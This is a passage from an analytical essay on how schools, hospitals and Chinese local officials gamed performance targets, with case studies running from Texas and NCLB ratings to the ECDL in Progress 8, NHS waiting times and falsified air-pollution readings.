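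Pupils in schools that risked the bottom rating did better on the state tests, were more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. In schools aiming for the higher Recognized rating, pupils gained nothing on average, and those with low scores later had less education and lower earnings. These schools had put more of their low-scoring pupils into special education, which exempted them from the tests that counted toward the rating.

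Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. In an invented school where 78 of 100 pupils pass and the target is 80 percent, the head can meet the target by exempting three pupils who would fail, because 78 out of 97 is just over 80 percent. In a school where 40 of 100 pass and the target is 45 percent, the head would have to exempt twelve. Exempting that many is much harder to hide, so teaching more pupils to pass may be more practical.

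Both kinds of school worked under the same formula and indicators. The effect on pupils depended largely on how easily a school could meet its target without teaching them.

### Making every group pass

No Child Left Behind extended the Texas approach nationwide. Schools had to reach the target in reading and mathematics for all pupils together and for each sufficiently large group, including racial groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. At least 95 percent of each group had to take the test. High schools also had to meet a graduation target. Missing nearly any one of these targets was enough for a school to fail, although the law made some exceptions for groups that were improving.

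Setting separate targets for each group made it harder for a school to hide one group's poor results behind a good average, and the participation rule made it harder to keep weak pupils away on test day. The extra targets also made a school more likely to fail by chance. A school with four groups that count has twenty targets, because the whole school and each group must meet targets for results and participation in two subjects. If it has a 95 percent chance of meeting each target, and the results are independent, it has only a 36 percent chance of meeting them all. A school with no separate groups has four targets and an 81 percent chance. Real results aren't independent, so the true gap would be smaller.

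Random variation matters because schools are small. Kane and Staiger found that the median elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade. States therefore ignored groups below a minimum size, but they could choose the minimum, and a higher one excluded more groups. In 2006 the Associated Press reported that nearly two million pupils' scores did not count in the results for their racial group. The states also wrote the tests and set the pass marks, and because the law required every pupil to pass by 2014, they had a reason to make passing easier.

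Many districts cut time for subjects outside the formula. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a Washington research group, 62 percent of districts said they had increased time for reading or mathematics in elementary schools since the No Child Left Behind Act, and 44 percent said they had cut time for other subjects or activities. Adding more groups of pupils to the formula could not prevent this effort substitution.

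### Graduation and chronic absence

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced the No Child Left Behind Act in December 2015. It required states to rate schools on test results, the progress of pupils learning English, high-school graduation rates, another academic measure for younger pupils, and at least one measure of school quality or student success. The academic measures together had to count for much more than the measure of school quality or student success. About three dozen states chose chronic absence for that measure, usually defined as the share of pupils who miss at least 10 percent of the school year.

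SREB's *Kentucky* lists chronic absence, school discipline and the closing of achievement gaps among the state's indicators under the act. Kentucky has since revised some of them. The Prichard Committee (2026), a citizens' group in the state, describes chronic absence as a new indicator for the 2027 school report card. The same revision adds individual pupils' growth and removes writing, because the statewide writing test is ending.

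Measuring chronic absence creates a threshold effect like the one on the tests. In a 180-day year, a pupil who misses 18 days counts as chronically absent. A school can improve its figure by getting a pupil with 17 absences to attend for the rest of the year, but not by cutting another pupil's absences from 40 to 30. Schools also keep their own attendance registers, much as New York's teachers graded their own pupils' exams.

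The clearest case of altered attendance records comes from Washington, D.C., where schools were under pressure to raise graduation rates. In 2017, WAMU and NPR reporters found that many graduates of Ballou High School had missed months of classes. A city audit then found that 937 of the district's 2,758 graduates that year, about a third, had received diplomas against district rules on absence or make-up courses. At another school, Dunbar, staff had changed graduates' records from absent to present more than 4,000 times. The district's graduation rate fell from 73 percent to about 69 percent the next year.

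Staff at Dunbar altered attendance records to protect the school's graduation rate. If an index had counted both attendance and graduation, the same false entries would have raised the school's score twice. Undeclared workers had the same double effect on the scores of Soviet factories.

Houston schools had used another method in 2000–01, when dropout was already part of the Texas rating. They recorded dropouts as having left for other reasons, such as a move to another school. State auditors examined the files of about 5,500 pupils who had left 16 schools and found that more than half should have counted as dropouts. One of these schools, Sharpstown High School, had reported no dropouts.

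These cases show how schools can fake graduation figures, but not how much of the national increase is false. In *Is the Rise in High School Graduation Rates Real?* (2023), Douglas Harris and colleagues found that graduation rates rose more in districts that the federal law put under more pressure, and that easier routes to a diploma explained only a small part of the increase. Make-up courses known as credit recovery became more common in Louisiana, the one state where they had detailed records, but not by nearly enough to account for the increase. They concluded that most of the rise was probably real.

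There is much less evidence on chronic absence. States had only just begun to use the new ratings when the pandemic closed schools and put state testing on "pause" (Bellwether, *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability*, 2020). Chronic absence then rose from about 15 percent of pupils in 2018–19 to about 28 percent in 2021–22. A change that large would hide any modest effect of the ratings, whether they improved attendance or led schools to falsify attendance records.

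### England's vocational equivalents

England has published school performance tables since 1992. For many years the main figure was the share of pupils who got a C or better in at least five GCSEs, the exams most pupils take at 16. As in Chicago, teachers had a strong incentive to concentrate on pupils close to the threshold, which here was a C.

Vocational qualifications also counted toward the five GCSEs. Some were worth four GCSEs each, so a pupil who passed one needed only one more GCSE to reach five. Schools increased their entries for these "equivalents" from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010. The economist Alison Wolf, who reviewed vocational education for the government in 2011, concluded that many of these qualifications had little or no value to employers or colleges.

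Ministers had already tried to limit the practice in 2006 by requiring English and mathematics to be among the five, but vocational courses could still supply the other three passes. After Wolf's review, the government cut the list of recognized equivalents from more than 3,000 to 125. From 2014, each equivalent could count for only one GCSE, and no more than two could count for any pupil. That year the national figure, including English and mathematics, fell from 59.2 to 53.4 percent, partly because a pupil's first attempt at an exam now counted instead of the best one.

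### Progress 8 and the computer driving licence

In 2016 the government replaced the five-GCSE measure with a composite called Progress 8. It has eight subject slots. English and mathematics take one each and normally count double, which makes ten units. Three slots are for other academic subjects, such as science, history and languages, and the last three are open to almost any GCSE or approved vocational course. Officials add up a pupil's points, subtract the national average for pupils who had similar results at age 11, and divide by ten. The school's score is the average across its pupils. A score of 0.5 means its pupils did, on average, half a grade better per unit than similar pupils nationally.

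This removed the threshold at grade C, because every grade counted for every pupil. It also compared pupils with others who had started at the same level, which gave schools less reason to prefer able children. But the problem of vocational equivalents remained. The European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using office software, could fill an open slot and counted as much as a two-year GCSE. Critics said schools could teach it in as little as three days, according to Tes, a newspaper for teachers.

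Suppose a pupil gets 7 points for the ECDL in place of the 4 they would have got in their weakest open slot. This raises their total by 3 points and their Progress 8 score by 0.3. To gain as much through ordinary study, they would need one grade more in each of three subjects that count only once. If the school enters every pupil and the others gain as much, the school's score also rises by 0.3.

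Many schools entered every pupil. In 2016 nearly one in five pupils finishing this stage of school took the ECDL certificate, according to FFT Education Datalab, a research group, which implies roughly 100,000 entries. According to a report described in Tes' *Computing exam changes are a turn-off*, the ECDL made up nearly four in ten of all computing exams at that stage.

Progress 8, a composite measure, limited how much an easy qualification could add to one pupil's result but made it useful for many more pupils. A qualification that had supplied four of the five passes under the earlier five-GCSE measure could fill only one of Progress 8's ten units. Under the earlier measure, however, an easy qualification helped the school only if it took a pupil past the target. Under Progress 8 it helped with almost any pupil whose weakest open slot it could improve, so schools had a reason to enter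 the whole year group.

It also made the problem easier to find. Because each pupil had other grades, FFT Education Datalab could see that the points for the ECDL were well out of line with the same pupils' GCSEs. Meanwhile, the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, raised concerns, and the exams regulator looked into the teaching time. In early 2017 the government announced that the ECDL would not count in the 2018 tables. The official reason was that it no longer had the characteristics of a technical award, according to *Primary Education*, a written answer to Parliament by the schools minister, Gibb (2017).

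The removal served as a rough test of how much the certificate had been worth. Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification* gives these averages:

| Share of pupils entered for the ECDL in 2017 | Progress 8 in 2017 | Progress 8 in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 percent | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| 80 to 89 percent | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

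A fall of 0.24 equals a loss of 2.4 points per pupil, or more than two grades in a single slot. The schools that had relied most on the ECDL went from clearly above the national average to slightly below it. Some of the change could have other causes, since the government was introducing new GCSEs at the same time. But FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard* (2018) gives figures for multi-academy trusts, which run groups of schools, and those with higher ECDL entry rates tended to fall further. Whittaker reported that the Inspiration Trust, which the academies minister, Lord Agnew, had founded, fell furthest among the trusts that had entered most of their pupils.

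Officials removed one easy course but kept the open slots that made easy courses valuable. Schools Week reported that schools had turned "in droves" to another IT qualification, so they didn't necessarily go back to longer courses.

Schools could also improve their score by losing pupils who were likely to do badly. Ofsted found that about 19,000 pupils in the last two years before GCSEs left their school between January 2016 and January 2017, and about half of them did not reappear at another state school. Some families had good reasons to move or to teach a child at home, so not all of these departures were gaming. But because Progress 8 is an average, one pupil who misses every exam can noticeably lower a small school's score. In 2018 the government limited how far a single very low result could count against a school.

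### Ofsted's report cards

Ofsted's inspectors visit schools and judge what the performance tables can't measure. Until 2024 they gave each school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Some failings decided the overall grade regardless of the school's other results. In November 2022 inspectors found Caversham Primary School in Reading good in teaching, behaviour and personal development, but inadequate in leadership because of problems with safeguarding, the protection of children from harm. The overall grade was therefore inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life the following January, before the report came out, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

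The government dropped the overall grade for state schools in September 2024. In November 2025 Ofsted began issuing report cards instead. Inspectors grade inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and wellbeing, and leadership and governance, each on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They judge safeguarding separately as met or not met.

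A report card is a dashboard of separate grades, so officials still have to decide which combinations justify intervening in a school. Ofsted commissioned Sinéad Mc Brearty of the charity Education Support to assess independently how the change would affect staff. Mc Brearty concluded in 2025 that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result.

By October 2026 inspectors had been using the new cards for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether schools were gaming them. The government also could not calculate Progress 8, the main national figure for comparison, for pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 or 2026, because the pandemic had cancelled their tests at age 11.

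## Hospital star ratings and waiting-time targets in England

In September 2001 the Department of Health gave each acute trust in England, a public body that runs general hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS), a single overall grade of zero to three stars. Zero meant the poorest performance and three the best, as the Health Foundation's *Performance ratings for acute trusts* explains. The ratings came out every year until July 2005 and eventually covered about 600 NHS organizations, including ambulance services. Each rating drew on dozens of indicators, but a handful largely decided it.

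### Nine key targets and a scorecard

The first ratings used 21 measures, nine of them for what the government called key targets, according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. By 2002–03 acute trusts had nine key targets and a "balanced scorecard" of 36 other indicators. Of these 36, 10 measured clinical care, 19 measured how the trust treated its patients and 7 measured its capacity. Most of the key targets were for waiting times.

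The raters looked at the nine key targets first. A trust that failed on several of them got a low rating whatever its scorecard showed, and the scorecard mainly separated good trusts from very good ones. The key targets therefore counted for more than the fifth of the score they would have made up if the raters had averaged all 45 indicators with equal weights. In 2001–02 Portsmouth Hospitals met six of its nine key targets but fell short on cancer waits, cancelled operations and spending. It got no stars, Public Finance's *More hospitals boost performance* reports. A manager had little reason to work on the other 36 indicators until the trust was on course to meet the key targets.

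A chief executive could lose their job over a zero rating, while three stars brought "earned autonomy" (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). This meant less interference from above and the right to keep some surpluses. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

An independent regulator took over the ratings in 2002–03, but ministers still chose the key targets, as one told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). Labour had won the 1997 election with shorter waiting lists among its five main pledges, so the ministers who chose which measures counted most had a strong interest in seeing those measures improve.

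Between the first and second ratings, the number of acute trusts with three stars rose from 35 to 46, and the number with none fell from 12 to 8. The health secretary, Alan Milburn, said hospitals were "raising their game". *Do star ratings really reflect hospital performance?* found no clear evidence for his claim. It also built a different rating from the same data to show how much the results depended on the method.

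### What the system took for granted

Bevan and Hood (2006) argue in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that such a system can work only if the measured part of a hospital's work represents the whole and gaming stays rare or does little harm.

"What's Measured Is What Matters" sorts NHS staff and managers into four types by how they might respond to targets. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" don't advertise their failures but don't hide them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. A few "rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. There would be little gaming if most people were saints or honest triers and targets didn't turn them into gamers. Otherwise, the measures would have to cover so much of the work that gamers could do little damage.

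Bevan and Hood infer that the design required this, but they don't show that ministers had thought it through. They doubted that honest behaviour would last, because an honest manager who lost a star to a less honest neighbour would learn to be less honest too. The government also did little to check whether managers were being honest. Much of the data came from the trusts being assessed, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood suggest that officials may have preferred not to look, much as Soviet ministries tolerated false reports that helped their own results.

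In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) drew on interviews with senior civil servants and found all three main forms of Soviet gaming in the wider British target system. Bevan and Hood list these as ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions, and they count manipulated reporting as an output distortion.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40 percent. The target became a key one for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

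Some of this improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the regulator, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If a service records its times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next once most ambulances have arrived. The corrected data instead had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as within eight.

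Accurately recorded times could also mislead. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classed this way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Services also differed on when the clock started. Critics alleged that some had moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, which would raise the percentage of calls that met the target but make rural patients wait longer. Checking the times against dispatch records would reveal altered times, but not the effect of moving a station.

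### Four hours in the emergency department

Accident and emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 percent of patients stayed longer. In April to June 2004, the official figure was 5.3 percent, even though more people were using the service.

Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals gamed waiting-time targets for emergency patients. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, because the waiting time did not count until they entered. Those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate rule required emergency patients to have a hospital bed within twelve hours of the decision to admit them, and some hospitals complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

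Patient surveys provide a partly independent check on the waiting times that hospitals reported. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 acute trusts reported seeing 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure 77 percent. The gap suggests that hospitals overstated their performance, but the 8-point rise in the survey figure suggests that waits also became shorter, since patients had no incentive to protect a hospital's star rating. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though there is no obvious reason why their memories would have become more favourable.

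Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour target in all 155 hospital trusts from 2003 to 2006. They looked for effort substitution and for gaming in the narrower sense of making waits appear shorter than they were. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

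Their study covers every trust, whereas much of Bevan and Hood's evidence comes from inspections, surveys of doctors and individual scandals. It can therefore show whether the target generally damaged other work that hospitals recorded. A statistical test on hospital data is much less likely to reveal patients waiting in ambulances, because they may not appear in the data until the waiting-time clock starts. Average results also don't rule out serious harm in a few hospitals.

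A peak in departures just before four hours is also hard to interpret, because an emergency department might have falsified times, moved patients to wards too early, or found doctors for people who would otherwise have waited six hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) concluded in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the four-hour limit saved lives even though it changed doctors' decisions. The peak shows that people responded to the target, but judging whether the response did any good requires data on patients' later health.

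### The waiting list

The government set a maximum wait for planned treatment, measured from a specialist's decision to admit a patient to the admission. The limit fell from 18 months in March 2001 to 15, 12 and 9 months in the following years, and then to 6 months in December 2005. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

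In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The cases ranged from junior staff following incorrect procedures to apparently deliberate manipulation. Three of the trusts had been doing this for about three years or more, so the practice began before the star ratings. In 2002 the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

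Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7 and 33 percent of organizations gamed their targets. The lower figure comes from the three trusts out of 41, and the higher from the third of ambulance services. They also think the ratings increased this share, but the studies looked at different services and used different methods, so they can't establish a trend.

The worst recorded harm occurred at a large hospital whose eye department met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The department falsified no data, but the cancellations and delays caused 25 patients to lose their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate.

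### England and Scotland

Scotland had the same kind of health service as England and followed the same general policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own health policy. It kept a 12-month limit on waits but did not publish hospitals' results or threaten their managers. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) could therefore compare how waits changed in the two countries.

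They estimate that the English targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. Their coefficients imply that the average wait fell by 4 to 5 days in England and rose by about 8 in Scotland, so much of the estimated 13-day effect comes from longer waits in Scotland. The estimate is right only if English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. Wales and Northern Ireland showed similar trends to Scotland, which makes that assumption more plausible.

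An earlier comparison of England with Scotland, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the targets reduced long waits in both published and unpublished data, although the results varied between the two. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales instead, and Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of that study also found shorter waits in England.

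Planned admissions in England rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland, so hospitals didn't cut waits by treating fewer people. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change significantly. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7 percent. Among emergency heart-attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of about 16 percent. Something other than the waiting targets may have caused these falls, because mortality did not differ clearly between hospitals under more pressure from the targets and the rest.

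Waits also did not pile up just below the limit. A hospital that let patients wait eleven months in a year with a 12-month limit would have had trouble the next year, when the limit was nine months. Ambulance services, by contrast, faced the same eight-minute target every year. The waiting-list limits followed a schedule the government had announced in advance, so a hospital's good performance one year did not make its next target harder. The falling limits and the fixed schedule probably weakened both the threshold effect and the ratchet effect.

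Managers could also shorten the list by removing patients or by suspending those they judged unready for treatment, which put their waits on hold. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would pass the limit within the quarter unless treated. For an average hospital, one more percentage point of pressure led to about 40 extra admissions a quarter, but also to about 14 extra removals and 8 extra suspensions.

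Propper and colleagues counted all the days between the decision to admit and the admission, so suspensions couldn't shorten the waits in their comparison with Scotland. Removals were a bigger problem for their method, because patients who were never admitted had no waiting time in these records and the waiting-list data didn't identify who had left the list.

Some removals were surely correct, since patients die, recover or have their operation elsewhere. Propper and colleagues think the increase was either proper upkeep of the waiting lists or too small to affect health overall. But their main evidence is deaths among hospital patients, which doesn't cover people who were never admitted. It also wouldn't have included the 25 people who lost their sight. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and that some of the suspended and removed patients may have been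 worse off.

The official data and the independent checks together indicate that long waits really did fall, though some figures were falsified and some patients the targets didn't cover were harmed. They don't support the view that most of the reduction was fake. The extent of the harm is much harder to estimate because nobody systematically collected the data needed to measure it.

### Mid Staffordshire

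The star ratings contained little information about the quality of treatment. A study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care, so a trust could keep three stars while running a dangerous department.

After 2005 the government replaced the stars with a system that relied more on trusts' self-assessments and routine data, with fewer site visits. Bevan and Hood warned at the time that this would make gaming harder to discover. The most serious failure of the period occurred under the new system, at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital.

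Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, went without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet, and some lay for hours in soiled bedding. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the trust had put access targets, its finances and its application for foundation status ahead of acceptable care. Foundation status gave successful trusts more independence. The trust had cut staff to save money, and it had declared in its self-assessments that it met national standards. The regulator responsible for foundation trusts approved its application in February 2008.

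These measures covered several aspects of the trust's work, but none of them would necessarily get worse if nurses had no time to feed patients. Cutting nurses' jobs directly improved the finances, so adding finances to the waiting targets gave managers another reason to make the cuts that were harming patients.

The four-hour figure was also unreliable. A nurse in the emergency department told the inquiry that senior colleagues had instructed staff to falsify waiting times.

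One measure did indicate a problem, as published mortality was well above what would be expected for the trust's patients. Managers and regional officials, however, concentrated on whether clerks had coded the patients' conditions correctly. This was worth checking, since poor coding can make a hospital look worse than it is, but it did not justify assuming that care was safe. The regulator's concern about the death rates, together with a campaign by patients' relatives, eventually led to an investigation. Francis thought it unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the mortality figures.

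### League tables since 2025

League tables of NHS trusts returned in September 2025, and the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said they would show where hospitals needed urgent help (Newton, 2025, *Best and worst-performing NHS trusts in England named in new league tables*). The tables are based on NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26*, which scores trusts on metrics taken from that year's national priorities, including waits for operations and emergency care, ambulance response times and finances.

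Officials score each metric from 1, the best, to 4. They average each trust's scores, rank the trusts and divide them into four equal groups called segments. A fifth segment is for trusts that need intensive support. Trusts with persistently low results face prompt intervention, while the best may get more freedom, according to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*.

The average lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another, which the key targets largely prevented. But one measure can still override the average, because a trust in deficit can't be in either of the two best segments, however well it treats its patients. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, calls this override "too blunt an instrument". It also complains that performance data are poor and that parts of the scoring are unclear.

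Scoring individual metrics reintroduces a threshold. On one measure of 18-week waits, NHS England gives a trust 1.00 if it reaches the level in its plan, and between 2.00 and 4.00 if it doesn't, depending on the shortfall. Suppose the scores rise evenly from 2.00 for a trust just below its plan to 4.00 for one that is 20 percentage points below. A trust that improves from 20 points below to 10 points below lowers its score by 1.00. A trust that is a tenth of a point below lowers its score by about as much when it reaches its plan.

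This metric also rewards a cautious plan. If two trusts each treat 62 percent of patients in time, the one that planned for 60 percent gets the best score and the one that planned for 65 percent doesn't. NHS England has the plans but does not currently publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell which trusts improved and which set low targets.

The initial segments depend on rank, so a trust can improve and still drop to a lower segment if others improve more. The West Bridgford Wire, a local news site, warns that differences between neighbouring trusts may be marginal and that an average can hide very uneven performance. NHS Confederation (2025), another body representing health organizations, said that without context the tables could give a partial or even misleading picture. These are criticisms of the method, not evidence that trusts have gamed it. The tables are still changing. NHS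 England's *NHS Oversight Framework* (2026) lists results as published on 10 September 2026, and these use revised metrics for 2026/27.

In 2025 NHS England paid trusts to check their waiting lists and remove people who no longer needed to be there, with the payment depending on how many entries they removed. Removing duplicates and patients who have already had treatment makes the figures more accurate. But a trust was paid just as much for removing someone who still needed an operation but hadn't answered a message. To tell the two apart, auditors would have to contact a sample of the people removed and ask whether they were still waiting.

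## Scorecards for Chinese local officials

In China, each level of government grades the leaders of the level below it. The central government sets targets for the provinces, provinces set them for prefectures (regions centred on a large city), and prefectures set them for counties. Superiors often need the same good figures as their subordinates, as they did in the Soviet Union. A leader's targets may cover growth, tax revenue, social order, work safety, pollution and Party affairs, each worth a number of points. Growth mattered most for much of the period after 1980, but since the early 2000s the central government has given more weight to safety and the environment.

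Officials may have responded to the added targets by giving up some growth for cleaner air, cleaner water or fewer accidents, by gaming the targets, or both. For example, a city can falsify its air data and still have cleaner air than before.

### Points and vetoes

In her 2003 article *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, the political scientist Maria Edin divided the targets into soft targets, hard targets and priority targets with veto power. Hard targets were mostly economic, such as tax revenue. Veto targets usually included birth control and social order.

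Suppose a county chief earns 92 points out of 100, but a protest reaches the provincial capital and triggers the social-order veto. A neighbour with only 70 points and no protest gets the bonus and can still hope for promotion. The first chief would have gained more from keeping the protest off the record than from any improvement in schools or roads.

Carl Minzner, a legal scholar, argued in his 2009 article *Riots and Cover-Ups* that such targets often worked against their purpose. Superiors counted the petitioners who took complaints to higher offices, so local officials sent people to intercept and detain them. Intercepting a petitioner lowered the count as much as settling the complaint did, and it was often quicker.

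### Does the grade decide promotions?

Scholars disagree about how much the grades matter for careers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. In 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that growth helped members of the Party's Central Committee rise in rank, but found that ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue did. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic performance mattered more at lower levels of government, which may explain some of the disagreement.

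There is less evidence on environmental performance. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) cites a study which found that both growth and environmental performance affected mayors' chances of promotion, but adds that growth remained the top priority. Officials can also respond to a grade that has little effect on promotions if they believe it matters.

### Blue-sky days

From 2001 to 2010, the main measure of a city's air quality was its number of "blue-sky days", when its air pollution index was no higher than 100. Officials rescaled the concentrations of three pollutants, and the highest of the three results became the day's index, so low sulphur dioxide could not make up for high levels of dust and soot. In practice, one pollutant, PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), was responsible for about 74 percent of the days that missed the limit.

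The number of blue-sky days fed into an annual environmental ranking of 113 cities, in which air quality was worth 20 points out of 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors got no points if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and all 20 if more than 85 percent were. Between those limits its score was

20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

where p is the percentage of blue-sky days. Each extra day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, up to about 310 days a year. Lowering the index on one day from 102 to 99 earned that tenth of a point. Lowering it from 300 to 150 on a dangerous day earned nothing. The share of blue-sky days also counted towards a national "model city" award, with a threshold of 80 percent from 2003 and 85 percent from 2007, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*.

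Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, was among the first to notice oddities in the pollution figures. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reported that in Chengdu in 2007, pollution was just under the limit on 52 days and just over it on none.

A cluster of days below the limit doesn't prove fraud, because a city near its target might close factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang therefore looked at whether the number of days dropped suddenly at the limit, like the gap just after eight minutes in the English ambulance times. Closing factories can reduce pollution, but weather also affects it, so no mayor can reliably get a PM10 reading just below the limit instead of just above it.

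They had confidential daily concentrations for each pollutant, which mattered because the formula that converts concentrations into the index can itself create a jump. In the PM10 data they found a suspicious drop in 61 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, and none in 50 others, including Shanghai. About five or six would be expected by chance alone. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which officials had little reason to falsify because those pollutants rarely determined whether a day counted.

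Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities on days with similar weather and visibility. Signs of manipulation were more common when the wind was weak but the air looked clear. On such days pollution could build up without residents seeing that the official figure was wrong. The visibility data came from weather stations, whose staff gained nothing by changing the readings.

Some of the manipulation may have exploited a loophole. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 valid hours of data, so a city could discard the most polluted hours and blame faulty equipment. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang later estimated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (2020) that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of its reported blue-sky days each year, or about 208 days over the decade.

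Their method tests only for manipulation near the limit. The earlier test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Ghanem and Zhang thought this unlikely, but later evidence suggests that under-reporting extended well beyond days near the limit.

### What automated monitors revealed

From 2012 the central government introduced a network of pollution monitors that sent their readings directly to it, so local officials no longer handled the figures first. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 separate comparisons of reported PM10 just before and just after cities switched to the new system. Real pollution shouldn't jump on the day a city changes its reporting system, but reported concentrations immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

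A chart published by the American Economic Association shows that the estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of cities and statistically significant in 33. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. Shifting a few days from just above the limit to just below it could hardly have lowered the average by that much, so cities had probably been under-reporting on many other days.

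The new equipment may also have read higher than the old, which could explain part of the increase but doesn't easily explain why the change varied so much between cities. Residents took the new figures seriously, and online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch. Some people had presumably been going without protection because the old figures understated the pollution.

### Xi'an

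Automated reporting made it harder to invent figures, but some officials changed the air that reached the instrument. In early 2016, staff of the environmental bureau in Chang'an, a district of the city of Xi'an, repeatedly entered a national monitoring station with a key that one of them had secretly kept, and stuffed cotton yarn into the air intake. The cotton filtered out particles, so the machine accurately measured air that was cleaner than the air outside. When the national monitoring centre noticed abnormal readings, staff went back to delete the security video.

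In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted station head Li Sen, district bureau head He Limin and several subordinates of damaging a computer information system, and sentenced them to between one and two years in prison. China's Supreme People's Court later published the judgment as Guiding Case 104, which lower courts should consult in similar cases. The case established that blocking a monitor's intake can be a crime even if nobody alters the software or the stored data.

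The convictions did not end the practice. In Linfen, Shanxi province, people acting for the head of the environmental bureau tampered with six national monitoring stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018. A court convicted him and 15 others. Both cities had automated monitors, but local staff could reach them.

### Clean water upstream

An official can also legally improve an automated reading by reducing pollution only near the instrument. The clearest evidence comes from rivers. After 2003 the central government set water-quality targets for its monitoring stations and began to consider the results in promotions. A station can detect only pollution that enters the river upstream of it.

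*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares polluting firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 river monitoring stations from 2000 to 2007. Officials had chosen the sites mainly for hydrological reasons, such as the river's depth and speed, before the readings affected anyone's career. Until 2003, upstream and downstream firms had similar productivity, profits and employment.

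Over the whole period, firms just upstream discharged about 57 percent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), than those just downstream. Their productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was at least 24 percent lower. They had installed more wastewater treatment equipment and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries. It disappeared a few kilometres upstream, because pollution from farther away has little effect on a reading.

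Local governments even charged the upstream firms higher discharge fees, although those firms discharged less. The pressure could be very direct. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports that in December 2017 one city ordered a list of polluting firms to close temporarily and tied the closure to readings at three monitoring stations.

The river data also provide evidence on the dispute about promotions. Under an informal rule, the leader of a prefecture cannot be promoted after reaching 57. The productivity gap was large where the Party secretary was under 56, but small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was older. Officials who could still be promoted acted as if the readings affected their chances, whether or not they did.

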